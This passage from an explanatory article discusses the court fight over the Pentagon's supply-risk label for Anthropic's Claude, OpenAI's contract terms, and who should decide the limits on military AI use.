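The majority of the Washington court found that keeping Claude in the department's systems presented a national-security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge in the majority worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and the other called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

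The rulings seem to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider penalties. Neither case is necessarily over. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology industry association, similarly complains of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since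 2018.

### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Rosen writes that OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purposes" but negotiated safeguards, which reportedly include restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also run its models only in the cloud and place security-cleared engineers in the Pentagon. A drone that has lost its link to jamming could not use a cloud-only model, but a networked weapon with a good connection still could.

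The contract isn't public, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's ban goes beyond what law and Pentagon policy already require. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked to the press, but he runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Less is known about other companies' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Because his January memo requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, those suppliers may well have accepted it, perhaps with side agreements like OpenAI's.

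### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei, because voters can remove those leaders and courts can try them and their officers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to letting a supplier the military depends on keep control over lawful uses. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions, a commander might not know which software she could use in an emergency.

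Anthropic holds that a maker may refuse a use it judges unsafe. Engineers often know better than their customers how a product fails, and an order from an elected government doesn't make the product more reliable.

In an ordinary purchase these principles don't conflict, since the government chooses what to buy and the company chooses what to sell. "Veto" is misleading for Anthropic's position, because the company could not switch Claude off and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The word would fit better if one company had a model that no rival could match, or if every supplier refused. A few executives could then set military policy, and the case for compelling them would be much stronger, especially in a war for national survival. Punishing a company is much harder to defend when the Pentagon could have stopped buying from it.

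The case for refusing also depends on the company's reason. If the dispute is about reliability, independent tests could do a lot to settle it, and the directive already requires them before the military fields a weapon. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company may decline work for moral reasons too, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority on moral questions, and elected officials have a better claim to settle them for the country.

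Company limits are a weak protection. A rival took Anthropic's place within hours, and Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare did not cover decision-support systems. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear whether Claude contributed to the mistake, but Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented it.

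Rosen concludes that contracts can't replace proper rules for military AI. Elected representatives would write a statute, and it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. The Senate bill is a step in that direction, but it would allow a weapon to choose its own targets. A company that considers such weapons unsafe would still have to decide whether to sell its software for them.
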